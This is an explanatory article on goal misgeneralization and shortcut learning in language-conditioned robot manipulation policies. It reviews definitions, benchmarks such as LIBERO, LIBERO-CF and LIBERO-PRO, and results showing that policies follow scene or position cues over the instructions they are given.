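# Goal misgeneralization in robot learning and language-conditioned manipulation

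## How a trained robot can end up with the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained system keeps its skills when conditions change but uses them for something its designers did not intend. For example, a robot arm trained to fetch a mug might, when the table is rearranged, reach smoothly, grip firmly and lift the wrong object. Roboticists more often call this a shortcut, meaning that the robot relies on a cue that predicted the right action in training but does not determine it. "Goal misgeneralization" is a stronger term from AI safety research, and it distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal competently from acting incompetently.

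### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these robots learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commanded movements. Training then adjusts a neural network, called the policy, until its output at each recorded moment is close to the movement the person commanded. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded moment as a separate example with the person's command as the correct answer. When the policy runs on its own, however, each movement changes the next camera image, and small errors can lead the robot into situations that no demonstration covers.

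An instruction-conditioned policy takes a sentence as an additional input. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, writes such a policy as π(A | o). The observation o contains the images, the instruction and the robot's joint state, and A is an action chunk, a short run of future actions that the policy outputs at once. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an instruction-conditioned policy built on a vision-language model, which has already been trained on images and text from the web. The hope is that this earlier training, which covers things like what a mug looks like, helps the policy control the arm. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built *π0* by adding an "action expert" of 300 million parameters to an open vision-language model with 3 billion. They trained the combined model on about 10,000 hours of their own demonstrations, covering 68 tasks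 on seven robot configurations, together with a large public collection.

π0 produces its chunks of 50 actions by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a movement in small steps. In training, the program takes a recorded chunk A, draws a chunk of noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture along with the observation and learns to predict the velocity A − ε, which points from the noise to the demonstration. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the velocity it predicts. For example, if the demonstrated action is the single number 0.6 and the noise is −0.4, the velocity is 1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 lead from −0.4 to 0.6. (Black and colleagues print the velocity with the opposite sign, but their update rule needs the sign used here, which *ScaleVLA*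 (2026) also uses.) Because the noise differs each time, the policy can reproduce several ways of doing a task, where a simpler method might average them into one that fails.

World-action models (WAMs) learn to predict future images together with actions, and most start from a model that generates video. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) distinguishes four designs. Some models generate the future images first and then infer the actions that would produce them; some feed the internal features of a video predictor to an action module; some generate images and actions jointly; and some predict images only as an extra training task. According to *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026), LingBot-VA and DreamZero still predict images while they control the robot, whereas Fast-WAM skips this step and outputs only actions.

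Behavioural cloning and flow matching compare predicted movements with recorded ones, and a WAM also compares predicted images with images from the same recordings. None of these training objectives specifies a goal, so any rule that reproduces the recordings will satisfy them.

### Three rules that fit the same recordings

A robot arm might be trained on demonstrations in which a red mug is always on the left of the table and a bowl is on the right. In each recording, the instruction is "fetch the red mug" and the arm does so. At least three rules fit this data equally well: fetch the red mug, fetch the mug, and fetch whatever is on the left. More recordings of the same kind would not favour one rule over another, and only a different scene could distinguish them.

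| Scene, with the instruction unchanged | "Fetch the red mug" | "Fetch the mug" | "Go left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug on the left, bowl on the right (as in training) | Red mug | Red mug | Red mug |
| Red mug on the right, bowl on the left | Red mug | Red mug | Bowl |
| Red mug and blue mug, changing sides between trials | Always the red mug | Either mug | Always the mug on the left |

Moving the mug to the right distinguishes "go left" from the other two rules, but "fetch the red mug" and "fetch the mug" still lead to the same behaviour. Distinguishing those two requires a second mug of another colour and several trials, since a policy with no preference for red will still pick up the red mug some of the time. If that policy chooses the left-hand mug when there are two, its behaviour in the third scene will match "go left", and the difference will appear only in the second scene.

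Every recording in the example also has the same instruction, so a policy can ignore the words without performing any worse in training.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on accidents such as the random starting values. The user's intention influences training only through the data. In the mug example, the data are correct but not varied enough.

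### Wrong goal or lost skill

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations under that name. They trained agents to play video games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. In one game, CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. A maze experiment is closer to the example of the two mugs. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, and it chose the gem in 89% of the trials that counted.

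Their definition runs as follows. Let R be the reward the designers trained for, the intended objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in a changed environment, the agent earns little of R because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward R′, its behavioural objective. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the path the agent takes:

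p_agent(path) = Σ_R p(path | R) η(R)

p_device(path) = Σ_d p(path | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals and the second over fixed, unoptimized rules of behaviour, which Langosco and colleagues call devices; η is the prior weight of each goal or device. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization when reward is low and a goal is, on average, a more probable explanation of the behaviour than a device. They checked the definition in a small grid of squares. A policy that walked to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started from another square, the probability was about 0.07. The second case is a capability failure, because the policy no longer acts competently towards any goal under changed conditions. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable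 in larger environments, so for a real arm the formula is mainly useful for specifying what the evidence would have to establish.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, with or without a reward. In the new setting, the model must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further tuning would let it do the task well, and its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. Neither condition requires the model to represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue it. Their main example is a simulated agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed the partner and accumulated losses, which is goal misgeneralization. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near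 the edge of the map, which is a capability failure.

An arm that should lift the mug but instead reaches left and cleanly lifts the bowl may be showing goal misgeneralization. An arm that stops halfway, or closes its gripper beside the mug, appears to have lost its skill. The first case is uncertain because the robot may have mistaken the bowl for a mug. Whether "goal" is the right word for these policies at all depends on ruling out such errors.

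*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what actions will do and one that scores the results. If the scoring part is biased, improving the predictor makes matters worse, because the system will pursue the wrong goal more competently. By the same reasoning, more grasping practice would help the arm that fumbles, but it would only make the arm that goes left better at gripping the bowl.

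Either definition needs care when applied to imitation, because a robot trained this way has no reward function. Its training score measures how closely it matches recorded movements, and there are none for a rearranged table. The intended goal therefore has to come from the demonstrations and the instruction, as understood by the person who gave them. Simulated test beds do have a formal test of success, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, but researchers use it to grade the finished policy, and behavioural cloning does not use it in training. In the mug example, the instruction makes it fairly clear which object the person wants. It doesn't specify whether the arm may push the bowl aside, so the demonstrations are the only guide on that point, and they may fit more than one answer. If the person requests something the robot has never handled, the goal is clear but the robot's skill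 is uncertain, so a failure may be little evidence of which goal it learned.

### From causal confusion to wrong goals

Researchers studying imitation learning described a related problem before the term "goal misgeneralization" existed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can match the recordings by braking when the light is on, and on the road it then fails to brake for pedestrians. A second network of the same design, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out, drives well. The extra information makes the driving worse, and ordinary checks miss the problem. In the game Pong, printing the previous action on the screen made the imitator better at predicting unseen expert moves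 but worse at playing. Causal confusion is a mistake about which features of the scene caused the demonstrator to act. It does not by itself amount to a wrong goal, and a car that fails to brake is not obviously driving towards anything else. But a robot that makes the same kind of mistake about which object the demonstrator was reaching for can learn a wrong goal.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focused on imitators that repeat their last action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) used the experimenter's freedom to choose the starting state to work out which features to hide from the policy, and tested this on two simple control problems. Meanwhile, safety researchers had settled on the term "goal misgeneralization", which Langosco and colleagues adopted from Shah and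 colleagues after first using "objective robustness failure". These two lines of research come together in work on instruction-following robots. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked two recent VLAs and two WAMs for a different object from the one in the scene's original instruction. The new object was in plain view and within reach, but in most trials the arm went for the original one.

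### The usual test beds and models

Four simulated test beds account for much of the evidence.

- **LIBERO**, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each; its Spatial, Object and Goal suites vary the layout, the object to pick up and the task to perform.
- **CALVIN**, by Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2021), in *CALVIN*, has 34 tabletop tasks in four environments, which the robot must carry out in chains of five instructions, in the hardest version in an environment absent from training.
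- **SIMPLER**, by Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, imitates two common real set-ups, so that researchers can test policies trained on real recordings; its results correlate strongly with those on the physical robots.
- **RoboTwin 2.0**, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboTwin 2.0*, has 50 tasks for two-armed robots and randomizes clutter, lighting, background, table height and wording.

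A test bed's design determines which wrong rules it can expose. All ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite use the same objects in the same arrangement, so a policy needs the instruction to tell the tasks apart but does not need to look for where the objects are. In RoboTwin, Chen and colleagues kept the scenes unambiguous by excluding clutter that resembles the task's objects. The clutter therefore will not include the blue mug needed to test whether a policy has learned "fetch the red mug" or "fetch the mug".

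A few models recur in the experiments. OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuning recipe for OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model predicts its action chunks directly, without flow matching, and scores 97.1% on LIBERO. The company Physical Intelligence developed π0 and its successor π0.5, which first writes out the next subtask in words and has cleaned homes that were not in its training data. SmolVLA, with 0.45 billion parameters, was trained on 22,900 episodes contributed by users. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 has 3 billion parameters, and its training data includes 20,000 hours of first-person video. Most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so apart from SmolVLA these are typical in size; *ScaleVLA*, with 552 billion, is an outlier. Several of the recurring models score so close to the maximum on LIBERO that, as Kadam and Parsa observe, the benchmark can no longer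 be used to measure what large-scale pretraining adds.

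## Policies that do the scene's usual task whatever they are told

A policy that scores 97% on LIBERO can do the benchmark's tasks, but the score doesn't show whether it used the instructions. Outside the Goal suite, each LIBERO scene normally comes with a single task, so a policy that recognizes the scene can make the right movements without using the instruction. A policy that relies on this scene shortcut chooses its behaviour mainly from the scene, and the problem becomes visible only when someone asks for a different task in the same scene.

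### Why the image is enough

A table with a mug, a bowl and a plate allows many tasks, but demonstrators usually record only a few. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace this to laboratory data collection, where an operator repeats one task many times in a fixed scene. A cabinet in the picture therefore almost always goes with the instruction "open the cabinet". A policy can then match the recordings without using the instruction, as in the red mug example.

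Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the competition between image and words with Bayes' rule. For an action a, an instruction l and an observation o (here without the instruction):

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

P(a | o) is the prior, the probability of the action given the image alone. P(l | a, o) measures how well the action fits the instruction. If a policy's prior is 95% for reaching to the mug and 5% for reaching to the bowl, and the instruction to pick up the bowl favours the bowl by 10 to 1, the weights are 0.95 × 1 for the mug and 0.05 × 10 for the bowl. The policy still goes for the mug about two times in three. The instruction would have to favour the bowl by more than 19 to 1 to make it the more likely choice. When the prior dominates like this, the instruction has some effect on the policy but usually too little to change what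 the arm does.

Lian and colleagues make a related point about the data:

I(l; a | o) = H(l | o) − H(l | a, o) ≤ H(l | o)

The left-hand side is the amount of information that instructions and actions give about each other once the image is known. H(l | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction given only the image. If a scene has ten equally common tasks, that uncertainty is about 3.3 bits. If it has only one task, the uncertainty is zero, so the demonstrations from that scene contain no information about how the movement should depend on the words.

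Both formulas describe the training data, but they do not determine what a policy will do with a new request. If nobody gave an instruction in a scene during training, its probability there is zero and Bayes' rule cannot be applied. The policy might still respond correctly, perhaps because it learned to fetch the bowl in other scenes. Fang and colleagues also suspect that the architecture contributes to the problem, because a VLA receives an image as hundreds or thousands of tokens (units of input) and an instruction as a few dozen. They did not test that explanation separately.

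### Taking the instruction away

One way to measure the prior is to run a policy without an instruction. Fang and colleagues did this with three VLAs trained on LIBERO with instructions. Lian and colleagues trained a policy on images alone, using a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with an action module attached. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
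|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0.5, with instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5, instruction removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| π0, with instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0, instruction removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
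| Lian and colleagues' model, trained with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| The same model, trained without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 | 71.4 |

On LIBERO's Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT does as well without the instruction as with it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a study that ran 21,350 LIBERO episodes, suggests this is because each task pairs its target with its own set of distractors, so the set of objects on the table identifies the task.

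On the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene, a policy without the instruction has to guess which task to do. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) puts the limit on its average success rate at 1/k for a scene with k tasks, whichever task it prefers. A policy that always opens the drawer succeeds every time on the drawer task and never on the other nine, while one that picks at random succeeds one time in ten on each, so both average 10%. Three of the four instruction-free results are within half a percentage point of 10%. π0 scores 3.4%, well below the limit, so it often completes none of the ten tasks.

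π0's average of 18.5% might suggest that it depends on language more than the others do, and so follows instructions better. But an empty instruction is itself something that the policy never met in training, and it can break a policy that does not understand instructions particularly well. When Fang and colleagues later asked for different objects, π0 touched the requested one about as often as π0.5 did. The model that Lian and colleagues trained on images alone avoids this problem, since the missing instruction is normal for it. Its average of 71.4% is a better estimate of how much of LIBERO a policy can do from the image.

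*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports the same pattern across five VLAs. Every model tested on both the LIBERO and MetaWorld benchmarks coped at least twice as well with a missing or wrong instruction on tasks with clear visual cues as on visually ambiguous ones. The effect varied widely in size, and one model failed all 500 episodes without an instruction. In a small test of 30 trials, a policy told *not* to do the task did it anyway 96.7% of the time.

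On RoboCasa, as on LIBERO, a policy can often succeed using images alone. Across 24 household tasks from the benchmark, Lian and colleagues' image-only policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for the version with instructions. The differences were larger on some individual tasks. For moving an object from a plate to a bowl, the image-only policy succeeded 26% of the time and the instructed one 60%. For putting a bottle in a cabinet and closing the cabinet, the image-only policy did better, by 70% to 46%. With 50 trials per task, some of this is noise, but the instruction seems to help in some scenes.

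Lian and colleagues' evidence from real recordings is weaker. On two large collections, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, the image-only policy reached a training error of 0.13, against 0.08 with instructions. They consider these errors comparable, but the image-only error is over 50% higher, so the instructions do carry information that the images lack. The image-only policy then almost never succeeded on SIMPLER, where the instructed version averaged 55.2%. They treat this as the key evidence for the shortcut. It does show that fitting recordings from images alone doesn't predict performance elsewhere. But a policy given no instruction in an unfamiliar scene has little information about what to do, so it would probably fail whether or not ordinary VLAs use the shortcut.

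### Scrambling the instruction

Jiang and colleagues gave the policy instructions that no longer specified the task. In one condition they replaced the names of objects with random nouns, and in another they replaced the whole sentence with an unrelated one, such as a remark about a lamp next to a horse. They then counted how often the policy still completed the original task.

On LIBERO's Object suite, π0.5 still succeeded in 96.6% of trials with random nouns and 64.9% with random sentences. FastWAM, one of the two WAMs tested, succeeded in 87.0% with random sentences. On the Goal suite, all four policies succeeded in only 4.0% to 12.0% of trials with random sentences, close to the rates for the policies without instructions. Results on RoboTwin 2.0 fell in between. On its standard version, the two VLAs succeeded in about 70% of trials and the two WAMs in about 92%. With random sentences,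 all four succeeded in 48% to 60%.

These results show that the words affect the policies' behavior. On the Object suite, a random sentence removes a third of π0.5's successes. But an odd sentence can disturb a movement without redirecting it, so to test whether words can redirect the arm, an experimenter has to ask for a different task that the robot could do.

### Asking for something else

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test whether a policy follows its instruction or does the scene's usual task. It keeps LIBERO's scenes but pairs each with a counterfactual instruction, a feasible request for something other than the task demonstrated there. The benchmark has four suites. CF-Spatial (15 tasks) targets objects that used to be background, CF-Object (10) targets a different object, CF-Long (10) adds new targets to tasks with several steps, and CF-OOD (15) targets objects absent from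 the LIBERO training data.

They scored every trial twice, once on the requested task ("faithful") and once on the task the policy learned in that scene ("biased"). For each, they recorded the grounding rate (the share of trials in which the gripper touches the relevant object) and the rate of full success. The two grounding rates can total more than 100% because an arm may touch both objects in one trial. Each cell below gives the faithful rate and then the biased rate, in percent, over 50 trials per task.

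| Policy | CF-Spatial, grounding | CF-Object, grounding | CF-Long, grounding | CF-OOD, grounding | Average grounding | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 / 84.7 | 2.0 / 99.6 | 4.0 / 62.9 | 6.0 / 87.3 | 4.7 / 83.6 | 0.4 / 78.6 |
| π0 | 70.9 / 37.1 | 6.0 / 59.4 | 20.4 / 83.1 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 28.8 / 63.0 | 9.6 / 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 / 61.3 | 11.4 / 68.8 | 51.6 / 58.4 | 20.7 / 74.0 | 30.8 / 65.6 | 13.2 / 60.9 |

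The biased success rates matter most here because a low faithful rate alone could mean that the policy had lost its skill. π0.5 still completed the old task in 60.9% of the trials that requested a different one, and OpenVLA-OFT did so in 78.6%. On CF-Spatial, however, π0 touched the requested object more often than the old one. A fourth model, X-VLA, completed the requested task on CF-Long in 47.6% of trials and the old one in only 9.1%, yet on CF-Object it never completed the requested task. The strength of the shortcut therefore depends on the policy and on the kind of request.

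Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials. The grasps clustered tightly around the usual object with the original instruction, and still centred on it with no instruction. With a counterfactual instruction, they spread over both the usual object and the requested one, which is roughly what one would expect if the instruction weakened the policy's bias toward the usual object without overcoming it.

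They then took the usual object off the table and repeated the CF-Spatial requests. Averaged over the three policies, grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and success from 20.0% to 40.0%. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. In many of the earlier failures, then, the policy had been able to do the requested task but failed because the usual object was present. The comparison is imperfect because removing an object also leaves fewer wrong things for the gripper to touch. Even without the usual object, OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 31.9% of trials, so the usual object cannot be the only cause of its failures.

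Jiang and colleagues made a stricter comparison by asking for a different object within reach. Every instruction in LIBERO's Object suite has the form "pick up the … and place it in the basket", and they changed only the noun. The destination and type of movement stayed the same, and every object appeared in the policy's training data, so an unfamiliar word or grasp is unlikely to explain a failure.

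| Policy | Approached original object | Completed original task | Approached requested object | Completed requested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 | 90.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| FastWAM | 98.3 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 96.3 | 84.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

(Percentages of trials in LIBERO-Object, from Jiang and colleagues.)

The two WAMs, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, did no better than the VLAs. A WAM learns to predict future images from recordings that also show the usual object moving in each scene, so its predictions could easily inherit the same bias and not make the policy follow the request more closely.

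π0.5 completed the original task less often than it approached the original object, and much less often than the 98.2% it achieves with the correct instruction. The new noun seems to have made its movements worse without changing their target. With that qualification, these trials are among the better candidates for the term "goal misgeneralization". The policies carry a task through competently, it is the wrong task, and they had training on the objects they failed to fetch. The test does not settle what the wrong goal is, however. The scene was unchanged, so the original object was also standing in its original place, and an arm heading for either would look the same.

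In *Ground, Guide, Act*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of test. They ran each policy twice in the same scene, once with a new request and once with an empty instruction, and checked whether it lifted the same object first. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT lifted the original object in 90.0% of 50 episodes, and OpenWAM, another world-action model, did so in 92.0%. When asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT never lifted it and lifted the original one in 94.0% of episodes. Its first choice matched the empty-instruction run 96.0% of the time. For π0.5 on LIBERO's long tasks, the match was 90.0%.

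### The same requests on real robots

Jiang and colleagues found much the same preference in six real scenes. π0.5 approached the original object in 80.8% of trials and the requested one in 10.8%. GR00T N1.7 approached the original object in 94.2% of trials and the requested one in 4.2%.

Fang and colleagues' tests on a real arm produced more varied results. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and one demonstration of each alternative, but none for objects meant to be new. They then ran ten trials per request and published what the arm attempted in each.

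| Scene, with the usual task | Request | Attempted the request | Attempted the usual task | Attempted something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical cups; pick up the middle one | Left cup | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| | Right cup | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Three drink cans; pick up the Coke | Sprite | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fanta | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Three corn cans; pick up the one on the table | Can on the plate | 8 | 0 | 2 |
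| | Can in the bowl | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cup, cube and basketball; pick up the cup | Cube (new) | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| | Basketball (new) | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Put the apple on the tray, then the banana | Banana, then apple | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| | Apple only | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The scene shortcut is clear in the trials with the identical cups and the apple. When asked for the apple alone, the arm put it on the tray, then went on to fetch the banana in eight out of ten trials. π0.5 almost always attempted the requested task with the drink cans, which have the same shape and differ only in appearance. One demonstration per alternative was apparently enough for the cans but not for "left" and "right".

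In the corn can trials, however, the arm chose the wrong can seven times but never the one on the table, which was the usual target, so the policy was not falling back on the scene's usual task. The same is true of three of the cube trials, in which the arm took the basketball, an object absent from its fine-tuning data. Fang and colleagues include these among their "counterfactual failures", a label that covers more than the scene shortcut. With only ten trials per request, a difference of two or three between rows may mean little.

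### What a fair test must contain

High scores on the standard LIBERO suites are not evidence that a policy follows instructions. A policy that has never received an instruction can average 71% on these suites, and policies that score above 90% mostly keep doing the old task when asked to do a new one.

A policy can't do well on the Goal suite without using the words, but it can do so without linking "bowl" to the bowl. Policies are trained and tested on the same ten sentences, so each sentence can work as a label for one of ten stored behaviours. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names with random nouns, π0.5 still succeeded in 81.5% of Goal trials, which suggests that the rest of the sentence was usually enough to identify the task. Some useful nouns did remain, such as "stove", which appears in the suite but not in the list of names to replace.

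Hou and Zhao wrote 59 additional tasks for existing LIBERO scenes, including the Goal scene, and checked in the simulator that each was physically possible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the original tasks and 21.4% on the additional ones. When the request named another object, it succeeded in 29.3% of episodes, with rates for individual tasks ranging from 0% to 80%. When the request named another destination for the same object, it failed all 260 episodes. Some of these failures may come from missing skill, because Hou and Zhao counted only completed tasks and their simulator check did not test whether π0.5 had learned the movements required.

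Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, state the basic requirement for a fair test formally. Let G be the set of goals that the robot could plausibly pursue in the scene, and g\* the intended one. Then

|G| ≥ 2, g\* ∈ G, and only g\* matches the instruction.

To test whether a policy follows language, a scene must allow at least two plausible tasks, with only the instruction indicating which is correct. Of the existing benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues compared, they credit only LIBERO-CF with giving different feasible instructions in the same scene, though their comparison omits LangGap. Their own benchmark surrounds the target with plausible alternatives, such as two more objects of the same kind in another colour or size. A policy that ignores the instruction and picks at random among three such objects will be right a third of the time, so a score is hard to interpret without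 the success rate for guessing.

A fair test also has to separate whether a policy chooses the right object from whether it can complete the task. For picking tasks, Zhao and colleagues award half a point for reaching the instructed object and half for lifting it. GR00T N1.7 reached the right object relatively often but rarely lifted it, which a plain success rate would not have shown. However, reaching for a wrong object and not moving both score zero, so experimenters also need to record what the arm did instead, as Fang and colleagues did. To attribute a failure to the policy's goal, they also need some evidence that the policy could have carried out the request. Jiang and colleagues provide this evidence by using only objects from the training data. Zheng and colleagues steered the gripper to a point above the requested object and then let π0.5 take over, which raised the share of requested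 objects it lifted from 40.0% to 91.5%.

*LA4VLA* (2026) describes a policy that appeared to follow opposite instructions almost perfectly when each was paired with the image recorded with it. With a different image from the same scene, one instruction-following score fell from 0.95 to 0.37. A test that always pairs an instruction with its own recorded starting view can therefore overstate how well a policy follows instructions.

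Finally, what the policy trained on before the test matters. Zhao and colleagues fine-tune each policy on scenes that contain competing objects, then test it on new scenes of the same kind. This measures whether a policy can learn to use instructions when its training data require it. LIBERO-CF measures what policies from ordinary LIBERO training, where most scenes had one task, do when the request changes. A policy could do well on the first test and still fetch the usual object when asked for a different one in a kitchen where its owner had only shown it one task.

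## Policies that reach for the place where an object used to be

When a robot arm reaches for an object in its usual place, it could be heading for the object or for the place. Moving the objects shows which, and many policies then go to the old place.

Some of these policies do respond to the instruction. In the mug example, suppose the robot had also learned "fetch the bowl" from demonstrations in which the bowl was always on the right. A policy could then go left for "fetch the red mug" and right for "fetch the bowl" without looking for either object. This is the instruction shortcut, in which the policy uses the words to select a remembered place or movement. Such a policy would pass any test that only checks whether a new instruction changes the movement, but it would fail if someone swapped the mug and the bowl.

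### LIBERO-PRO and its instruction error

A standard LIBERO test uses the same instruction, objects, background and success condition as training, with only slight changes to the starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the benchmark with five larger changes: moving the objects (Position), changing their colour, texture or size (Object), rewording the instruction (Semantic), asking for a different target or action (Task), and changing the background or lighting (Environment).

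In tests of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, success reportedly fell from above 90% to nearly zero on most Position and Task tests. The clearest exception was on the Goal suite, where π0.5 succeeded in 38% of Position episodes and the other two models succeeded in none. When a target was gradually moved away from its original position, success dropped to zero beyond 0.2 simulator distance units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5.

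One task asked the robot to put the salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. They concluded that the models had memorized action sequences and layouts. But both results fit either shortcut, because the instruction and most of the scene were the same as in training.

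An appendix to *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic problem with the Task and Semantic scores. LIBERO-PRO writes each changed instruction into a task file, but its released evaluation code took the instruction from the file's name, which still had the original wording. On the Task test, the policy therefore received the old instruction while the simulator checked for the new task, so a policy that followed instructions perfectly would have scored close to zero. The Semantic test repeated the standard test with its original wording, so a high score was no evidence that a policy understood paraphrases.

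The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the error. Chen and colleagues applied the recommended fix and remeasured the scores, with 500 episodes for each combination of suite and change. They left out Environment because the public release lacks the files for it. Each cell lists the success rates of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, in that order, in percent.

| Suite | No change | Semantic | Object | Position | Task |
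|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 / 93.6 | 98.0 / 88.8 | 98.0 / 93.0 | 46.6 / 1.2 | 53.0 / 51.4 |
| Object | 98.6 / 95.6 | 99.0 / 97.6 | 94.4 / 86.0 | 18.2 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 9.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 / 94.2 | 94.6 / 93.8 | 88.8 / 76.0 | 34.2 / 2.2 | 21.2 / 10.0 |
| Long | 91.8 / 89.0 | 90.8 / 88.4 | 66.8 / 54.6 | 9.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 10.2 |

The conclusion that both models cope with rewording still holds, although the original test could not have supported it. Task scores are low but well above zero, particularly on Spatial. A hand-written program given every object's position completed 90 of 100 Task episodes on the Object suite, so impossible tasks do not explain the low scores there.

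Earlier Position and Object scores remain valid because those tests don't change the instruction. Task and Semantic scores from the released code are unusable unless the testers corrected the instruction themselves. Zhou and colleagues also reported that π0.5 and similar models behaved as usual when given strings of random letters. If those strings passed through the same code, the models never received them.

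### Telling the two shortcuts apart

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the Position and Task changes together to find out which shortcut a policy takes. It used LIBERO's Object suite, where every task places its target at one of two fixed positions. An object's training place is the position it occupied in its own demonstrations. The Position test swaps the requested object with another one. The Task test leaves the scene unchanged but requests a different object in it, using the exact instruction from that object's own demonstrations.

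| How the policy chooses | Position: objects swapped, same instruction | Task: same scene, another object requested |
|---|---|---|
| Scene shortcut | Target's training place | Place of the scene's usual target |
| Instruction shortcut | Target's training place | Requested object's training place |
| Finds the named object | Target's new position | Requested object's current position |

The Position test cannot distinguish the shortcuts, because both lead to the same spot. The Task test distinguishes them if the three destinations in its column are different places. Zhang and colleagues used the five of the suite's ten scenes that meet this condition.

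They recorded where the policy first closed its gripper and assigned that closure to the nearest object. The table counts these first closures, which show where the policy chose to reach even when the grasp failed. Two of the six models are new here: TurboVLA, a small model built for speed, and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that generates its movements as a sequence of tokens. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA ran 100 episodes per test, and the other four ran 200.

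| Policy | Position: training place | Position: moved target | Task: place of usual target | Task: requested object's training place | Task: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

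Five of the six models look the same in the Position test, but the Task test separates them. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and, in most episodes, SmolVLA went to where the scene's usual target stood. π0 and π0-FAST went to where the newly requested object had stood in the demonstrations where it was the target. In these scenes, that spot held a third object that was not involved in either the usual task or the new request, so the scene alone would not have sent the arm there.

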